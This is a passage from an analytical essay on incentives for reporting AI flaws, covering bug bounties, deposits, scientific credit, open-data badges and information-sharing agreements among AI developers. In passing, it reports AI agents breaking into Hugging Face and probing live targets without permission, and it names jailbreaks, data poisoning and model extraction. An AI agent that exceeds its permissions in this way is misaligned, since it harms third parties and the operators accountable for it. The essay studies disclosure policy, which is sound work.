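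Ending payment stops the mass sender only if she wants nothing except money. Many people who sent false reports to curl seem to have believed the AI tool and thought they were helping. If helping is worth even $2 to them, a report that costs $1 is still worth sending without a bounty. The newcomer in the table gives up when payment ends because her report takes real work. If she also used AI and needed only half an hour, she would report without payment. Cutting the bounty to $50 is worse than ending it, because the newcomer still gives up but the mass sender continues, and she would stop only if the bounty fell to $20.

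A refundable deposit is the only rule in the table that deters the mass sender without also deterring the newcomer. The recipient keeps the deposit if the report is false, so a mass sender who is wrong 95% of the time loses an average of $24.70 from a $26 deposit, slightly more than the $24 she would otherwise gain. The newcomer loses an average of $18.20, which still leaves her well ahead. The deposit would have to rise with the reward. Someone with a 1% chance of winning $10,000 gains $100 on average, so deterring her would take a deposit of about $100. Raising the deposit with the claimed severity would also discourage senders from calling everything critical.

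Stenberg has considered an entry fee and rejected it, though he hasn't ruled it out for the future. Taking payments from many countries is complicated, and refunds, complaints and disputed card payments would create more work for a team that already has too much. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting fees. He also thinks a fee would keep out some people who have found real problems, and he called even a refundable one "rather hostile" for an open project.

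Some of these objections would be weaker for a large AI developer, which already has staff to handle payments, but the objection that deposits exclude people would be stronger. A nurse who has seen a medical chatbot give a dangerous answer is unlikely to pay $26 to report it. A deposit also gives the recipient a financial reason to reject reports, unless it gives forfeited deposits to charity. The recipient would also have to decide whether to refund deposits for honest mistakes. About 43% of the reports curl received earlier in 2026 described real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities, and it would be unfair to keep deposits from people who send such reports. If the same share of the mass sender's reports described real bugs and the recipient refunded those deposits, it would need to charge about $46 to deter her.

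Reputation limits cost honest newcomers no money. HackerOne lowers a user's score when a recipient rejects a report as not applicable, and a platform can restrict how many reports someone with a low score or a new account may send. Stenberg found that this worried only established users, because anyone else could open another account the next week. In the table, limiting new accounts to one report at a time leaves the mass sender with $24 for each account she opens, so the limit works only if opening an account costs her more than that. Checking identities would raise the cost, but it would also deter people who need to stay anonymous, such as employees reporting on their own company. A strict limit also delays the second report from a newcomer who finds two serious flaws in the same week.

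curl tried other ways of holding senders responsible. It asked them to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Stenberg also ridiculed offenders in public. One of them later told him that this had ruined his professional life, and their conversation reminded Stenberg that such people are often just misled. In terms of the inequality, public ridicule raises H, the harm a contributor expects from reporting, for everyone who isn't sure of being right. Newcomers are the least sure.

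Required proof works best when the recipient can test it automatically. If a program can run the sender's demonstration and reject the report when the demonstration fails, a false report takes almost no staff time. If 5 of 100 reports are confirmed, automatically rejecting 80 false ones would reduce the work per valid report from 40 hours to 8. curl similarly requires proposed code changes to pass about 200 automated checks before anyone looks closely at them. Stenberg says these submissions have not caused the same trouble as vulnerability reports.

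However, proof of a bug no longer shows that the reporter put in much effort. Stenberg wrote in October that producing a working demonstration used to be a complicated part of the job and now takes "a prompt or two". A demonstration also doesn't establish whether the bug endangers anyone, which he says AI tools still judge badly. Google's stricter requirements in March didn't prevent the pause six months later, although it isn't clear how many reports they applied to. An automatic test would also need many repetitions to catch AI flaws that appear only occasionally. Newcomers who can program will still be able to provide proof, with AI's help if necessary, but people who saw a chatbot do something dangerous once and didn't save the conversation won't.

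Paying for fixes rather than reports gives the recipient something closer to what it needs. Google suggests its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects, as an alternative to the bounty it paused. Stenberg (2026) complains in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* that few people who report flaws to curl help fix them. A fix is also easier to test than a claim, because the recipient can check that the flaw is gone and that everything else still works.

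AI-written fixes are still unreliable. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) describes a test by researchers at the security company 1Password, in which 49.3% of AI-written fixes left at least one way to exploit the flaw. Only 26% fixed the problem without side effects, which is why the mass sender's return in the table is low. The newcomer's return is even lower because the example assumes that a fix would take her four more hours. A recipient that paid only for fixes would lose reports from everyone who can find a flaw but not repair it. For a company's own AI model, that includes almost every outsider, because outsiders can't change the model. The developer could instead pay extra for test questions that reliably trigger the failure, which its engineers could use to check their repair.

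Recipients can also spend money on checking reports instead of on rewards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies have promised $12.5 million to open-source security organisations, partly to help with poor reports, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). At $50 an hour and two hours per report, the full sum would pay for checking 125,000 reports. Paying for checks does not discourage false reports, but it places no extra requirements on newcomers.

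## Credit, priority and public recognition

curl no longer pays people who report vulnerabilities, but it still names them in the advisories it publishes with its fixes. This costs the project almost nothing, and it can be worth a lot to someone who wants a job in security or the respect of other researchers. Scientists have worked for this kind of reward for centuries. Most of the evidence about it comes from them and from the volunteers who write Wikipedia.

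### How priority rewards disclosure

In a 1957 paper, the American sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain why scientists quarrel so bitterly over who discovered something first, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. He argued that science expects people to produce original knowledge and then give it away, keeping only other people's recognition that the discovery was theirs. A rival who takes the credit therefore takes their entire reward. Merton thought vanity could not fully explain the quarrels, because modest scientists had them too, and friends with nothing to gain often took up the fight for them.

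*Toward a new economics of science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994) explains why it makes sense to reward scientists for being first. Outsiders can't easily see how hard a scientist works, so they reward results. A second discovery of the same thing adds little, so the reward goes to whoever was first. A scientist can establish that she was first only by disclosing what she found, so she earns credit by giving everyone the knowledge. Rewarding only the winners would leave most scientists with nothing in most years, so universities also pay them a salary. Independent researchers who look for AI flaws often compete for credit without a salary.

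*Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (Dasgupta and David, 1985) contrasts scientists, who add to a common stock of knowledge, with technologists, who want to profit from what they discover. AI companies employ both kinds of people. A company's researchers may want credit for describing a failure that its managers would rather keep from rivals.

Rewarding priority also encourages haste. In structural biology, teams work faster and less accurately on the proteins that offer the most credit, and this pattern is weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. Scientific American points out that a winner-take-all rule can also encourage secrecy. In practice, the losers of these races usually still publish, though they get less attention.

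Leonid Tiokhin and colleagues used a computer model to test possible reforms, as Lab Manager's *How to Foster Innovation in Science* describes. When simulated scientists competed to be first, they came to use small samples, which made their results less reliable. Giving runners-up more credit reduced the problem. So did making each study harder to start, because scientists then gained less by rushing on to the next one. But large rewards for negative results made samples even smaller, since a hasty study that found nothing was then well rewarded too. An AI developer that wants to credit people for failing to break its safeguards should therefore ask for a record of what they tried.

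When credit goes only to the first person to report a finding, people get little reward for providing some of the most useful safety information. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak after it works twice. A colleague then runs it 500 times and finds that it usually fails. Separately, a hospital administrator logs 40 near misses of a kind that somebody has already described. The researcher gets the credit, although the developer may learn more from the other two.

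### Credit for AI safety information

The simplest form of credit is a name in a security advisory or a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. OpenAI thanked dozens of outside testers by name in its 2023 system card for GPT-4. Such a list shows who took part, but not what each person found.

Database entries can give more specific credit. The AI Incident Database suggests a citation for each incident that names the person who submitted it. The AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID, gives each report a number and a date, and grades it by its evidence. An "issue" is based on one or a few examples, an "advisory" on several incidents, and a "measurement" on data and a defined metric. A measurement that passes a set threshold or statistical test becomes a "detection". This gives some recognition to the colleague who ran the jailbreak 500 times, because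 her work would earn a higher grade than the original report.

Researchers can also write a paper about a flaw or win a prize at a hacking contest. A paper probably helps academics most, since universities already count papers when they hire and promote. Few hospitals promote nurses for adding useful entries to a database. *Novelty, Consistency, Transparency*, a paper on the incentives for open science, notes that nobody has yet shown that awards for openness influence researchers other than the winners.

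### Secrecy, delay and anonymity

A contributor who earns credit by publishing has a reason not to wait for a fix, because someone else may publish first. In a hypothetical case, a researcher values the credit for a flaw at $2,000, but only if she is the first to publish it. The developer asks her to wait 90 days, or about 13 weeks, with a 5% chance each week that somebody else will publish the same flaw. She has a 51% chance of still being first after the wait, so waiting cuts the expected value of the credit to about $1,030. If runners-up received half the credit, the expected value would be about $1,510. If everyone accepted the date of her private report as the date of discovery, she would lose nothing by waiting. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues faced this risk after they found a way to extract part of a commercial language model through its ordinary interface. They told the affected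 companies and waited before publishing in March 2024, and within days another team posted much the same discovery.

Scientists once used anagrams to claim priority for a discovery without revealing it. In 1676, Robert Hooke published the letters of his law of springs in alphabetical order, and he revealed the sentence two years later. A researcher today can publish a hash, a short code computed from her report. Nobody can work out the report from the hash, but anyone can check that the two match once she releases the report. She would still have to send the full report to the developer privately, since the developer can't work it out from the hash either. She could also cheat by publishing hashes of many guesses and revealing only the one that turned out to be right.

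Some contributors can never publish their findings. The biology bounties have confidential terms, so researchers depend on OpenAI or Anthropic for any public credit. The companies could still confirm that a named person had found a serious flaw without describing the flaw.

Credit normally requires a name, which anonymous contributors don't give. Longpre and colleagues made contact details optional in FLARE-AI, their tool for sending one report to many recipients, after experts warned that requiring them would deter anonymous reports. The form still encourages people to give their details, because developers can't ask follow-up questions without them. One compromise is a pseudonym. Many security researchers build a reputation under one and can reveal their identity later if they want an employer to know. A pseudonym gives less protection to an employee whose company could guess who wrote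 the report from the details of the incident.

### Badges for open data

Research data is a public good too. To encourage sharing, some journals put a small badge at the top of articles whose authors have made their data public. *Psychological Science* introduced badges in January 2014. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) examined 2,478 articles from that journal and four other psychology journals that had no badges.

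| Share of articles reporting open data | 2012–2013 | January 2014 to May 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| *Psychological Science* | 2.5% | 22.8% |
| Four journals without badges | 3.3% | 2.1% |

By the first half of 2015, the share at *Psychological Science* had reached 39.4%. Articles with badges also shared their data more reliably. All 46 had data in the stated place, and 38 had data for every study they reported. Of the 18 articles in the journal that claimed to have data online but had no badge, 14 had data in the stated place and only 7 had all of it. To earn a badge, authors had to use a public repository and show the editors that they had met the criteria, so these checks may explain the difference as much as the wish for a badge does.

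Even so, the data alone were often not enough to check the results. *Incentivising research data sharing*, a review of the field, describes an attempt to reproduce the numbers in 25 articles with badges. The researchers succeeded with nine articles on their own and six more with the authors' help. They blamed the difficulties mostly on unclear descriptions of the analysis.

The rise in sharing looks too large and sudden to be a coincidence, but badges may not have caused all of it. The journal changed other rules at the same time, including its requirements for describing methods, and authors who favoured openness may have started sending it more of their work. Several of the study's authors also worked at the Center for Open Science, which created the badges.

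A randomised trial had a much less encouraging result. Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020), in *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, studied 160 articles that the medical journal was about to publish. The researchers behind 80 of the articles received an email offering a badge if they shared their data, and the rest received an email without the offer. Each group shared two datasets. If badges had raised sharing to the 22.8% seen at *Psychological Science*, about 18 of the 80 would have shared. However, so few people shared data that the trial can't rule out a smaller effect, such as a doubling of the sharing rate.

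The contrast makes sense if a badge is a small reward. Medical researchers have to protect patients' privacy, and they received the offer when they had nearly finished with the article. Psychologists often have less sensitive data, and in 2014 many of them were worried about famous results that nobody could reproduce, so a badge for openness may have meant more to them. In the inequality, a badge raises R slightly, which matters only where effort and expected harm are already low.

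People may also do only what the badge requires. *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* compared 240 articles from that journal with 240 from a similar one. Badges seem to have raised data sharing by 7.6 percentage points but had no visible effect on code sharing. Of the *Biostatistics* articles that offered data or code, 64% had broken links, compared with 40% at the other journal. A permanent badge gives authors no reason to keep the link working. To avoid the same problem, credit for an AI incident report could depend on the contributor answering questions afterwards.

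### Awards and citations on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors work unpaid, and many use pseudonyms. They sometimes thank each other with a barnstar, an informal award that appears on the recipient's page. In a study published in 2012, Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt selected 200 editors from the most productive 1% who had never received a barnstar, and gave one to each of 100 chosen at random. Over the next 90 days, the recipients were about 60% more productive than the others.

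When Restivo and van de Rijt repeated the experiment in 2014 with less active editors as well, awards again led only the most productive to do more. Less active editors who received an award were more likely to leave, perhaps because they felt that they hadn't earned it or that they had now done enough.

Jana Gallus (2017) ran an experiment with 4,007 newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia, and a randomly chosen group of them received a symbolic award. The award increased the share who were still active the following month by about 20%, and some of the effect lasted for a year. It was meant for newcomers, whereas a barnstar usually recognises unusual effort. This might explain why the two experiments had different results for less active editors. A developer could similarly thank people for their first valid report, instead of recognising only those at the top of a leaderboard.

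Experts respond to credit too, though only modestly. Yan Chen and colleagues invited almost 4,000 academic economists to comment on Wikipedia articles about subjects they had studied. About 45% expressed interest when the invitation didn't mention any personal benefit, and economists were 13% more likely to do so when told that the article might cite their work. Those who commented wrote more, and their comments were better, when the article closely matched their own research. A developer that wants an expert's view of a possible flaw may therefore gain more from choosing the right person than from promising credit.

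Recognition can also crowd out motivation. Carly Robinson, Gallus and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with 15,329 American school pupils. Promising an award for perfect attendance had no effect on average, and pupils who received a surprise award for past attendance missed more school afterwards. Follow-up surveys suggested that the award led pupils to believe they had attended more than their classmates and more than the school expected. This is a version of the "bad news" explanation of crowding out. Similarly, a developer that heavily praises someone for a second report may lead her to think that two reports are enough.

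Public credit may make a contributor look vain, though it doesn't make her look greedy, as cash can. In Bénabou and Tirole's model of image, the more publicity a good deed attracts, the more onlookers suspect that the person did it for the publicity. Public credit seems likely to harm motivation less than a token payment would, because people who report flaws generally expect thanks and would notice if they got none.

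### GISAID's rule for shared virus data

GISAID, a database of virus genomes, gives people credit when others use the information they share, instead of for publishing first. It opened in 2008 after a dispute about bird flu. Indonesia had stopped sharing virus samples when it learned that an Australian company had used one of its strains to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to afford. Scientists elsewhere could also publish papers about such samples without involving the people who had collected them.

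GISAID users must register and agree to acknowledge both the laboratory that obtained a sample and the one that submitted its genome. They must also make their best efforts to collaborate with the laboratory that obtained the sample, and they may not pass the data to people outside the system. By 2023, laboratories had shared more than 15 million coronavirus genomes through GISAID. The pandemic gave them an urgent reason to share anyway, so the total doesn't show how much these terms contributed. But scientists in poorer countries have defended the terms as protection against better-equipped laboratories that could analyse and publish their data first.

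Critics think the drawbacks of this protection outweigh its benefits. In January 2021, hundreds of scientists signed a letter urging laboratories to put coronavirus genomes in fully open databases, because GISAID's ban on resharing data made large joint analyses harder. A sharper dispute followed in March 2023 over genetic data that Chinese researchers had uploaded from the market in Wuhan where many of the first known COVID-19 patients had worked or shopped. An international group found traces of raccoon dogs, which can carry the virus, in samples that had tested positive for it. When the group published a report before the Chinese team's own paper appeared, GISAID accused it of breaking the terms and suspended its members' access. The group replied that it had offered to collaborate.

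GISAID's "best efforts" rule is vague enough for both sides in a dispute to believe they were right, and GISAID both wrote and enforced it. An AI incident database could avoid some of these problems by requiring only acknowledgement, giving contributors a fixed period in which to publish first, and letting an independent panel settle disputes. It would also need an exception for urgent warnings, since a hospital shouldn't have to wait for a paper to be published before it learns that a medical chatbot is giving dangerous advice.

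### One flaw in several developers' models

Priority is harder to assign when a flaw affects many companies. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Their reporting system, FLARE-AI, would require only one form, but in July 2026 it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

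Longpre and colleagues set no rule for who gets the credit, or any bounty, when several developers receive the same report. A rule could build on their report format, which includes an author, a creation date and a unique identifier that every recipient could cite in its advisory. The date alone wouldn't settle a dispute, because FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default and so has no independent record of who reported first. A database that received the report could keep that record.

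Suppose a researcher reports a flaw to five companies on Monday, but someone else reported it to one of them the previous Friday. If each company assigns credit separately, she is first at four of them. If all five share a single record, the other person is first at every company, although he warned only one. She would then get no credit for protecting the other four, and the next person in her position would have less reason to report a flaw widely.

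The companies would also have to agree on what counts as the same flaw. Security researchers who advised Longpre and colleagues warned that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports instead of their exact wording. If companies used it to reject duplicates, the similarity threshold they chose would also affect who gets credit. Someone could claim a new discovery by changing a few words if the software rejected only nearly identical reports, but rejecting loosely similar ones could deny credit for a different attack that needs its own fix.

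A better approach would be to credit different kinds of work separately. Lauren McIlvenny, who advises the FLARE-AI project, points out in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who finds a problem in one system usually isn't checking whether others share it. A second researcher who checks adds something valuable, even though she ranks second when credit goes by priority. The CVE programme, which assigns standard identifiers to software vulnerabilities, already lets a record credit people as finders, reporters, analysts or coordinators, as well as those who develop or verify a fix. AI databases could copy these roles and add one for showing that a flaw also affects other models.

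### Disclosure as publicity

Companies want recognition too. A developer that publishes its model's failures can look honest, and a frightening failure can make the model look powerful. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. The report received wide coverage, but some security researchers complained that it left out the technical details other companies would need to detect the same attackers. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so it may have shared more in private.

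A wish for publicity can affect which incidents a company discloses, even if its disclosures are true. A dramatic attack that the company detected and stopped makes a better story than a dull failure that reached thousands of customers. Counting disclosures would reward companies for publishing more of these dramatic incidents. An exchange could instead ask its members which reports had led them to change something, and publish the totals for each reporting company. Members might give friends too much credit or withhold it from rivals, but a company would find it harder to earn this recognition through publicity alone.

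## Reciprocal sharing between AI developers

AI developers can also reward each other with information, by sharing with companies that share in return and withholding from those that don't. This information can be valuable because the same flaw often affects several companies' models and, as Zhu and colleagues point out, reporting it to one developer doesn't get it reported to another any sooner.

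### When sharing lasts

Suppose two developers repeatedly choose whether to share what they have found. A developer that shares loses c and the other gains b, which is larger than c. If both share, each gains b − c per round. In any single round, however, a developer does better by withholding, because it avoids losing c and still gains b if the other shares.

The prospect of future rounds can keep them sharing. Let d be the weight that a developer puts on the next round compared with this one, so that with d = 0.9 a gain of 10 next round is worth 9 now. Suppose also that each developer stops sharing for good once it sees the other withhold. If withholding is always seen, a developer that withholds gets b once and nothing afterwards. One that keeps sharing gets b − c every round, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − d) in total. Sharing lasts when

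(b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ b

or more simply when d is at least c/b. With b = 10 and c = 4, d must be at least 0.40.

Now suppose that the other developer notices withholding with only a chance q each round. A developer that withholds gets b in the first round, has a 1 − q chance of getting it again in the second, and so on until the other notices. Sharing lasts when

(b − c)(1 − d(1 − q)) ≥ b(1 − d)

which is the same as d ≥ c/(c + q(b − c)).

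| Chance per round that withholding is seen (q) | Average rounds before it is seen | Lowest d at which sharing lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.93 |

At d = 0.8, for example, sharing is worth 30 in total. Withholding is worth 10 if the other developer always sees it, but nearly 36 if the other developer has a 10% chance of seeing it.

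These thresholds are easier to meet when the developers have something to exchange more often. If money next year is worth 10% less to a company because of interest, d is about 0.99 for monthly rounds and 0.90 for yearly ones, both high enough for sharing to last even when q is 0.1. But if the company also sees a 20% chance each year that a new law, a quarrel or its own lead over its rivals will end the exchange, its yearly d drops to 0.72. It would then withhold information unless its partner had roughly a one in four chance of noticing.

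A larger group can make the threat stronger. In a group of six, an expelled member loses the findings of five companies. If each company's findings are worth 10 to it, and it still loses only 4 by telling all five others its own, the threshold at q = 0.1 falls from 0.87 to about 0.47. This works only if the members are willing to expel a company, and they may be reluctant to expel the one that contributes the most valuable findings.

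### Why withholding is hard to see

A developer that shares nothing may be withholding findings, or it may have found nothing or not looked. Suppose an honest developer finds something worth sharing in one month out of four, and one developer in ten withholds everything. An honest developer will be silent for six straight months about 18% of the time. After six silent months, there is only a 38% chance that a developer is withholding, so a partner that ended the exchange then would usually be punishing an honest developer. After a year of silence, the chance that the developer is withholding is 78%.

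*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. If a firm had not discovered an incident, its earlier silence was not evidence of bad faith, but it did suggest that the firm should have been looking harder.

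Companies that look for problems in their models can find far more than they could usefully share. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, relaying a report by Axios, says that the two companies and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did something an independent evaluator would consider problematic. Many are not public, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. A developer could regularly send its partners minor jailbreaks while withholding the one failure that reveals what its next model can do. Its partners would have little reason to suspect this because they would still be receiving reports.

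Outsiders with access to a company's records could raise q. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the leading AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has backed the idea. They could confirm that a company had shared the findings an agreement required, without revealing anything else the evaluators saw.

### Conditional cooperation

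In the model, companies care only about their own gains. People are often more generous than that, but many adjust their generosity to what others do. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr tested this in a 2001 experiment with 44 students in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so contributing one cost the student 0.6 but earned the group 1.6. The students stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, and the experimenters paid them real money based on some of these answers.

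About half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Nearly a third gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave. Another 14% gave more as the others' contributions rose to about half their tokens, but gave less as those contributions rose further. Most of the conditional cooperators gave slightly less than the others' average, which helps explain why contributions usually fall when people play such games repeatedly.

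A single free rider can start the decline even if every other company exactly matches the average of what the others shared. Suppose three companies each share 10 findings in the first year and a fourth shares none. For each of the three, the others' average is 6.7, so it shares that many in the second year. By the fourth year, each shares about 3, and the group's total has fallen from 30 to about 9.

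Punishing free riders can prevent this, but it can backfire if members misidentify them. In a 2012 experiment, Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner let players pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group. When players could see who had contributed, stronger punishments left everyone better off on average. When the display sometimes wrongly showed that a player had not contributed, ordinary punishment left the players worse off than no punishment. AI developers are closer to this second case. They are also companies with lawyers and shareholders, so experiments with students may be a poor guide to how generous they will be at the start.

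Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn (2003) modelled information sharing between companies that want to protect their computer systems. In the model, sharing benefits every firm by letting it reach the same level of security at lower cost. Without an added incentive, however, each firm tries to use the others' findings while withholding its own, and the firms together spend too little on security. Firms that share also cut their own security spending because they can rely on each other's work. Security can improve or worsen, depending on how much of that spending the shared information replaces. An exchange of information about AI flaws could similarly lead each member to test less, so its benefits depend on how much testing members still do as well as how much they share.

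### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of preparation by members' experts and lawyers. During that year, the Forum also tried a simpler form of sharing, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models.

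The agreement covers three kinds of information.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks; data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from |
| Threats | People trying to steal or tamper with a model, and the methods they use |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks; the ability to act without human control |

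The Forum limited the agreement to serious risks so that the right technical teams would take part and get information they could use. So its members probably wouldn't use the agreement to warn each other that a medical chatbot sometimes recommends a dangerous dose.

Recipients may use the information for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, including building tests, strengthening safeguards, detecting attackers, repairing their own systems and creating training data that closes a known safety gap. These limits should lower c, because a rival isn't allowed to use a finding to improve its product in other ways. But they are hard to enforce, because an engineer who has studied how a competitor's model fails can't forget it when she returns to other work.

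*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reported that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used it to develop guidance and test data for questions about biology and computer security that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. In May, the Forum added that the information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not name any of them.

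The Forum has not said publicly how many findings members have exchanged under the agreement or whether each must contribute a minimum, though the members may have a private rule. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six companies contribute or two supply most of the findings while the other four mainly read them. Publishing each company's total might make the most open member look the least safe, so the Forum could instead publish only a combined total and the number of members that contributed.

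The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, described the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which is not a Forum member, systematically shares information about incidents or model failures with other companies. The previously undiscovered incidents of summer 2026 came to light more than a year after the members signed. They don't prove that the agreement failed, because companies can't share what they haven't found, and the Forum hasn't said whether its members used the agreement to warn each other once the search began.

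### What companies disclose about sharing

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included sharing information about AI risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept these commitments. It divided the commitments into 30 indicators, four of which concerned sharing, and gave each company a point for every indicator the company had publicly satisfied.

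| What the company had shown | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| It shares non-public information with government | 2 |

Every company earned the first point by joining a consortium that the US government had set up, whether or not it shared any information with the consortium. The point for a forum that shares information about risks went mostly to members of the Frontier Model Forum. Joining a group is much easier than contributing to it, so these scores show little about how much each company shared. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the government point through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

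The scores could also be too low. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published by the end of 2024, three months before the Forum's agreement, and the companies had not promised to publish their private exchanges. A company that shared a lot in confidence could score zero. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require each company to report, perhaps after six months, what it has done to meet them, and especially whether making the commitment changed what it did. A member of a sharing agreement could report this without disclosing any flaws, for example by stating how many of its partners' reports had led it to change a safeguard.

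### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A newer proposal would replace some of this discretion with fixed duties. The Open Secure AI Alliance formed in late July 2026 and had more than 120 members a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). On 4 August it published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names NASA's aviation reporting system as a model because it collects voluntary, confidential reports and uses them for learning.

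SAFE's members would agree to report incidents in which an AI system breaks into someone else's system or exposes confidential information. They would also report some near misses, and cases in which a system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. Under a rule quoted in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, believing that a target was simulated may explain an incident but doesn't remove the duty to report it. The rule seems to have been written with the Hugging Face break-in in mind.

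| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

Withholding is easier to detect when the rules define which events members must report. If an agent breaks into another company, the victim may notice, and a member that files no report within four business days has clearly broken the rule. For these incidents q could be quite high, but it would stay low for near misses inside a company's own test environment, which no outsider would notice. SAFE would also require members to preserve evidence such as prompts, the agent's actions and its permissions, which would help an investigator check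 later whether a member had left something out.

In return, members would have to publish an account of many of their worst incidents within a month, and the draft gives them no formal legal protection for doing so. A vice-president at Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but Nvidia helped to write the draft, and the companies with the most to disclose had not joined. Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance, although their models had caused the incidents that prompted the proposal.

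SAFE still appears to be a draft. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists it as a current request for comments. The alliance has continued to grow. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced in October that the software company was joining, but it doesn't mention SAFE. There is no public sign that the exchange has begun to accept reports. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. If that body also handles incidents, the developers with the most to report will have less reason to join SAFE.

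### Access in exchange for contributions

An exchange can tie what members receive to what they give. In its early years, the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies tell each other about attacks, required full members to supply at least 1,000 new samples of malicious software a day. It later adopted a points system that gives more credit for useful context, such as how an attacker used a file, and members have to earn enough points to stay in.

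Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, applies the same idea to individuals. Visitors can read a little for free, but they get a year's access only if they contribute something, such as a review or their salary details. Ioana Marinescu and colleagues (2018), some of whom worked for Glassdoor, found that reviews written under this rule were less extreme than voluntary ones. People with ordinary jobs don't usually bother to describe them, and the rule gave them a reason to. A similar rule for AI developers might lead them to report routine near misses as well as dramatic attacks.

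Both rules prevent the simplest kind of free riding, in which a member reads everything and contributes nothing, but the same minimum may not suit every member. Suppose an exchange with 20 members requires each to share 12 findings a year. A large developer makes 40 findings and a small one makes 3. The large developer can share the 12 that reveal the least about its models and keep the other 28 to itself. The small developer is nine short. If access is worth $60,000 to it and it can write a filler report for $100, it will spend $900 on nine of them to stay in. If each of the other 19 members then spends $100 checking each filler report, the total cost to them is $17,100.

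Rejecting the filler would solve that problem, but the exchange would then have to exclude the small developer. It would lose three genuine findings a year, and the small developer's customers would lose the protection that everyone else's findings could provide. Security companies can meet a daily quota more easily because they routinely collect malicious software in bulk. An AI developer might discover a serious flaw once a year, and a hospital that only uses AI systems might discover one in a decade. Glassdoor's rule has the same weakness, since someone looking for a first job may have nothing honest to contribute.

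The exchange could set the minimum according to each member's size, or count other useful work towards it. For example, a small developer could help the group without finding new flaws by testing whether a flaw that someone else found also affects its own model. If the exchange awarded points for reports that led another member to change something, rather than for volume, members would find it harder to earn points with filler, and the large developer would have a reason to share its more important findings.

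A more basic problem with any rule that depends on exclusion is that withholding safety information can endanger the public, whereas Glassdoor harms almost nobody else when it shuts out a reader. If members of an exchange know how to make a rival's model explain how to build a biological weapon, punishing the rival by withholding this puts the public at risk. The members would probably warn the rival anyway, so it can expect a warning even if it doesn't share.

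In the repeated-sharing model, the threat of expulsion is much weaker if an expelled developer still receives urgent warnings. If those warnings are worth half of b, the lowest d at which sharing lasts doubles from 0.40 to 0.80, even when withholding is always detected. If they are worth 60% of b or more, the developer has no selfish reason to share at any d below 1. An exchange should still send urgent warnings to everyone, because withholding them from expelled developers would be worse. It could still reward contributors by reserving useful but less urgent material for them, such as test sets, collections of old jailbreaks and detailed analyses of what went wrong.

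### Rivalry and antitrust law

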